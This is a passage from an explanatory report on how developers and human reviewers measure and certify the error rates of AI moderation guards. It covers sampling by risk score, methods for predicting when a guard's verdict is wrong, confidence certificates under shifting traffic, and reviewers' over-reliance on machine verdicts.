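The overall violation rate is 0.086%. Sampling by band takes about 34,000 labels, compared with 112,000 for a simple random sample. In practice, the developer doesn't know the violation rates in advance, so it has to estimate them from a small pilot sample in each band.

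The reduction in labeling can be smaller in practice. Wei and colleagues tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, and it reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. They trained the scoring classifier on comments from a different community, which probably limited the reduction. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people assign the final labels.

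Pinterest chooses individual items with a probability based on their views and risk scores. Each item is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In production, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as choosing by views alone. But relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a very strong preference for high scores made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate preference did. A low-scoring violation in such a sample represents a great many unseen items, so a few of these violations can change the estimate substantially.

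The lowest band still needs human review, because a violation unlike anything in the training data may get a score near zero. Even if reviewers found no violations in the 18,800 texts they checked from that band, the band could still contain more than 140.

### Where people can help

| What people do | Errors they can catch | Errors they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | Gaps and contradictions in the policy | A classifier that misapplies a clear rule |
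| Rule on cases where models disagree | Unclear rules and mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that the models share |
| Review high-priority flags | Wrongful flags, and misuse across many exchanges | Violations without a flag |
| Check random samples | Any common error | Rare errors, unless the sample is very large |
| Hear appeals | Wrongful blocks that users notice and contest | Missed violations, and errors that users can't see |

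People who rule on disagreements between models spend their time on difficult cases and can clarify the rules as they go, as Berlin and Swanda propose. However, if every model treats questions about anti-cheat software as requests for cheats, these reviewers will never see those posts. A moderator who reviews flags or hears appeals would notice the mistake quickly.

Reviewers can also get a reliable estimate with the least work by checking flagged texts. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct, to within 5 percentage points, however rare violations are in the overall traffic. The sample must come from all the flags, because reviewers who see only the high-priority ones will probably overestimate how often the rest are right.

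Appeals come only from people who noticed a decision and were willing to contest it, so the number of appeals doesn't show how common wrongful flags are. Developers can still use appeals to find specific mistakes, particularly those that affect a group few reviewers belong to. For missed violations, the nearest equivalent is a report from another user. But Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the measured share of views that went to violating content. Some users don't report such content because they were looking for it, and a private chat with a model has no other users to report a violation.

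Only random or score-based samples can measure both kinds of error, so they should have a fixed share of reviewers' time even when the queue of flags is long. In the earlier forum example, with 10,000 posts a day, a moderator could check all 690 or so flagged posts in two hours. If the moderator spent another 50 minutes a day on 300 random posts that had passed, they would find about one missed violation a day. After a month, the forum would have a rough estimate of its miss rate and almost 30 examples of violations its guard missed. Violations are much rarer on a service with 100 million exchanges, so it would have to sample by score instead of at random.

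### Predicting when a guard is wrong

Some companies can't let staff read users' exchanges at all. In *CorrectGuard*, presented in October 2026, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman offer a partial substitute for human checking. They give a second model the text and the guard's verdict, and have it predict whether the verdict is right. That model learns to do this from public datasets that already have labels, so nobody needs to read the private text.

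The researchers tested the method on 13 datasets, each time keeping one out of training to represent unfamiliar traffic. Their best results came from GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt. The table compares this setup with assuming that the guard is always right.

| Guard | Guard's verdicts that were right | Correct predictions by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion parameters | 58% | 84% |
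| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% |

These datasets are full of attacks, so the guards look worse than they would on ordinary traffic. When the verdict is yes or no, predicting whether the guard is right amounts to giving a second verdict. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect GPT-5.4's greater ability, and GPT-5.4 can make the same mistakes as the guard, as any second judge can. The improvement was also uneven, and with Qwen3Guard the best version helped on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

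The method is more useful for choosing which verdicts to check again. For this, the researchers used smaller models that output a probability. A company that accepted only the verdicts with the highest probabilities, and tolerated errors in 15% of them, could accept between 38% and 52% of all verdicts, depending on the guard, and send the rest to a stronger model.

But the probabilities can't replace a measurement of the guard's accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking verdicts but not for estimating how many are right. They also tried a version for stricter privacy rules, in which the second model receives only a scrambled numerical summary of the text. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, this version could accept less than 2% of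 the verdicts from two of the three guards.

### What a guarantee covers

A developer who can collect human labels can also use them to certify a guard. In *Available Guardrails* (September 2026), Priye, Wang and colleagues study systems that act on their own only when confident enough and otherwise hold back, for example by passing the case to a person. A certificate might guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of these automatic actions are right.

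To get a certificate that the error rate is below 10%, the developer fixes the confidence threshold and then has people check a fresh sample of the actions. The system passes if the sample contains so few errors that a system with a true error rate of 10% would do as well at most 5% of the time. With 179 checked actions, a system can make up to 11 errors and still pass. A system with a true error rate of 5% would pass about 80% of the time.

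| Separate guarantees | True error rate | Checks needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

A company that wants separate guarantees for 50 rules or languages would need 22,500 checks in total if the true error rate is 5%. At 9%, it would need about 670,000, because the error rate is so close to the 10% limit. A developer should therefore find it much easier to certify a clear rule against threats than a contested one against offensive jokes. If the automatic action is to block a text, the certificate covers only the blocks, so the guard could still let many violations through.

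The guarantee applies only while the traffic resembles the sample. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when the traffic changes, using a system that sorts users' requests by purpose. When a type of request that the system couldn't handle became more common, precision fell to 75%. Reweighting the old labels to match the new mix of requests raised precision to 94%, but the system then acted on only 46% of requests.

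A change in which label is correct for a given text is worse, because the texts themselves look the same as before. This happens to a norm classifier when a company revises its policy or a harmless word becomes an insult. Reweighting can't help, since it relies on visible differences between the old and new texts. When such a change affected 5% of cases in the experiment, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision only by roughly halving the share of requests the system acted on. At 10%, the recalibrated system stopped acting altogether. When the change affected 2.5% of cases, monitoring raised an alarm within 2,000 checks only 11% of the time.

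After a policy change, a developer should treat an old certificate as expired and collect new labels. Unannounced changes, such as new slang, are harder to handle because the developer may not notice them until people check recent texts.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Human checks are less useful if reviewers accept whatever verdict they see. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

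Deference can also distort the statistical corrections. The classifier described earlier flags 2% of exchanges when the true rate is 1.1%. If reviewers see its verdicts and accept half of its wrongful flags as violations, the corrected rate is about 1.6%. More labels would only make this wrong figure look more certain. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form showed human labellers the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this draws their labels towards it.

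*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people relying too much on automated advice and four that did not. Overreliance was weak or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own work, and stronger among crowd workers with no stake in the result. Professional moderators might therefore defer less than crowd workers, though *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which human moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions.

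A simple way to reduce over-reliance on the machine's verdict is to have reviewers decide before they see it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that this worked in earlier experiments. Adding an explanation is less dependable. It helps when it makes the verdict easy to check, but it can also increase over-reliance. A moderator who reads a guard's reasoning first may therefore be a worse check on the guard than one who reads only the policy and the post. Reviewers should also get flagged and unflagged texts in the same queue, because a queue of only flagged texts reveals the verdict.

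All these methods also treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of acceptable texts as violations, a true violation rate of 0.1% will look like 0.6%. Pinterest validates its measurements against the majority vote of three people for each item. If the three people's mistakes were independent, voting would cut the 0.5% error rate to less than 0.01%, but it triples the work.

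Privacy rules can prevent a company from reviewing a random sample of real exchanges. The company could ask some users for permission to review theirs, but people who agree may write differently from those who refuse.

How much disturbing material reviewers see depends on which texts they check. A random sample of passed texts is mostly harmless and probably more tedious than distressing, while nearly everything in a good guard's queue of high-priority flags may be disturbing. Sampling by score falls in between. In the example with three bands, reviewers would read less than a third as many texts as in a simple random sample (34,000 rather than 112,000) but see almost three times as many violations (about 260 rather than about 96).
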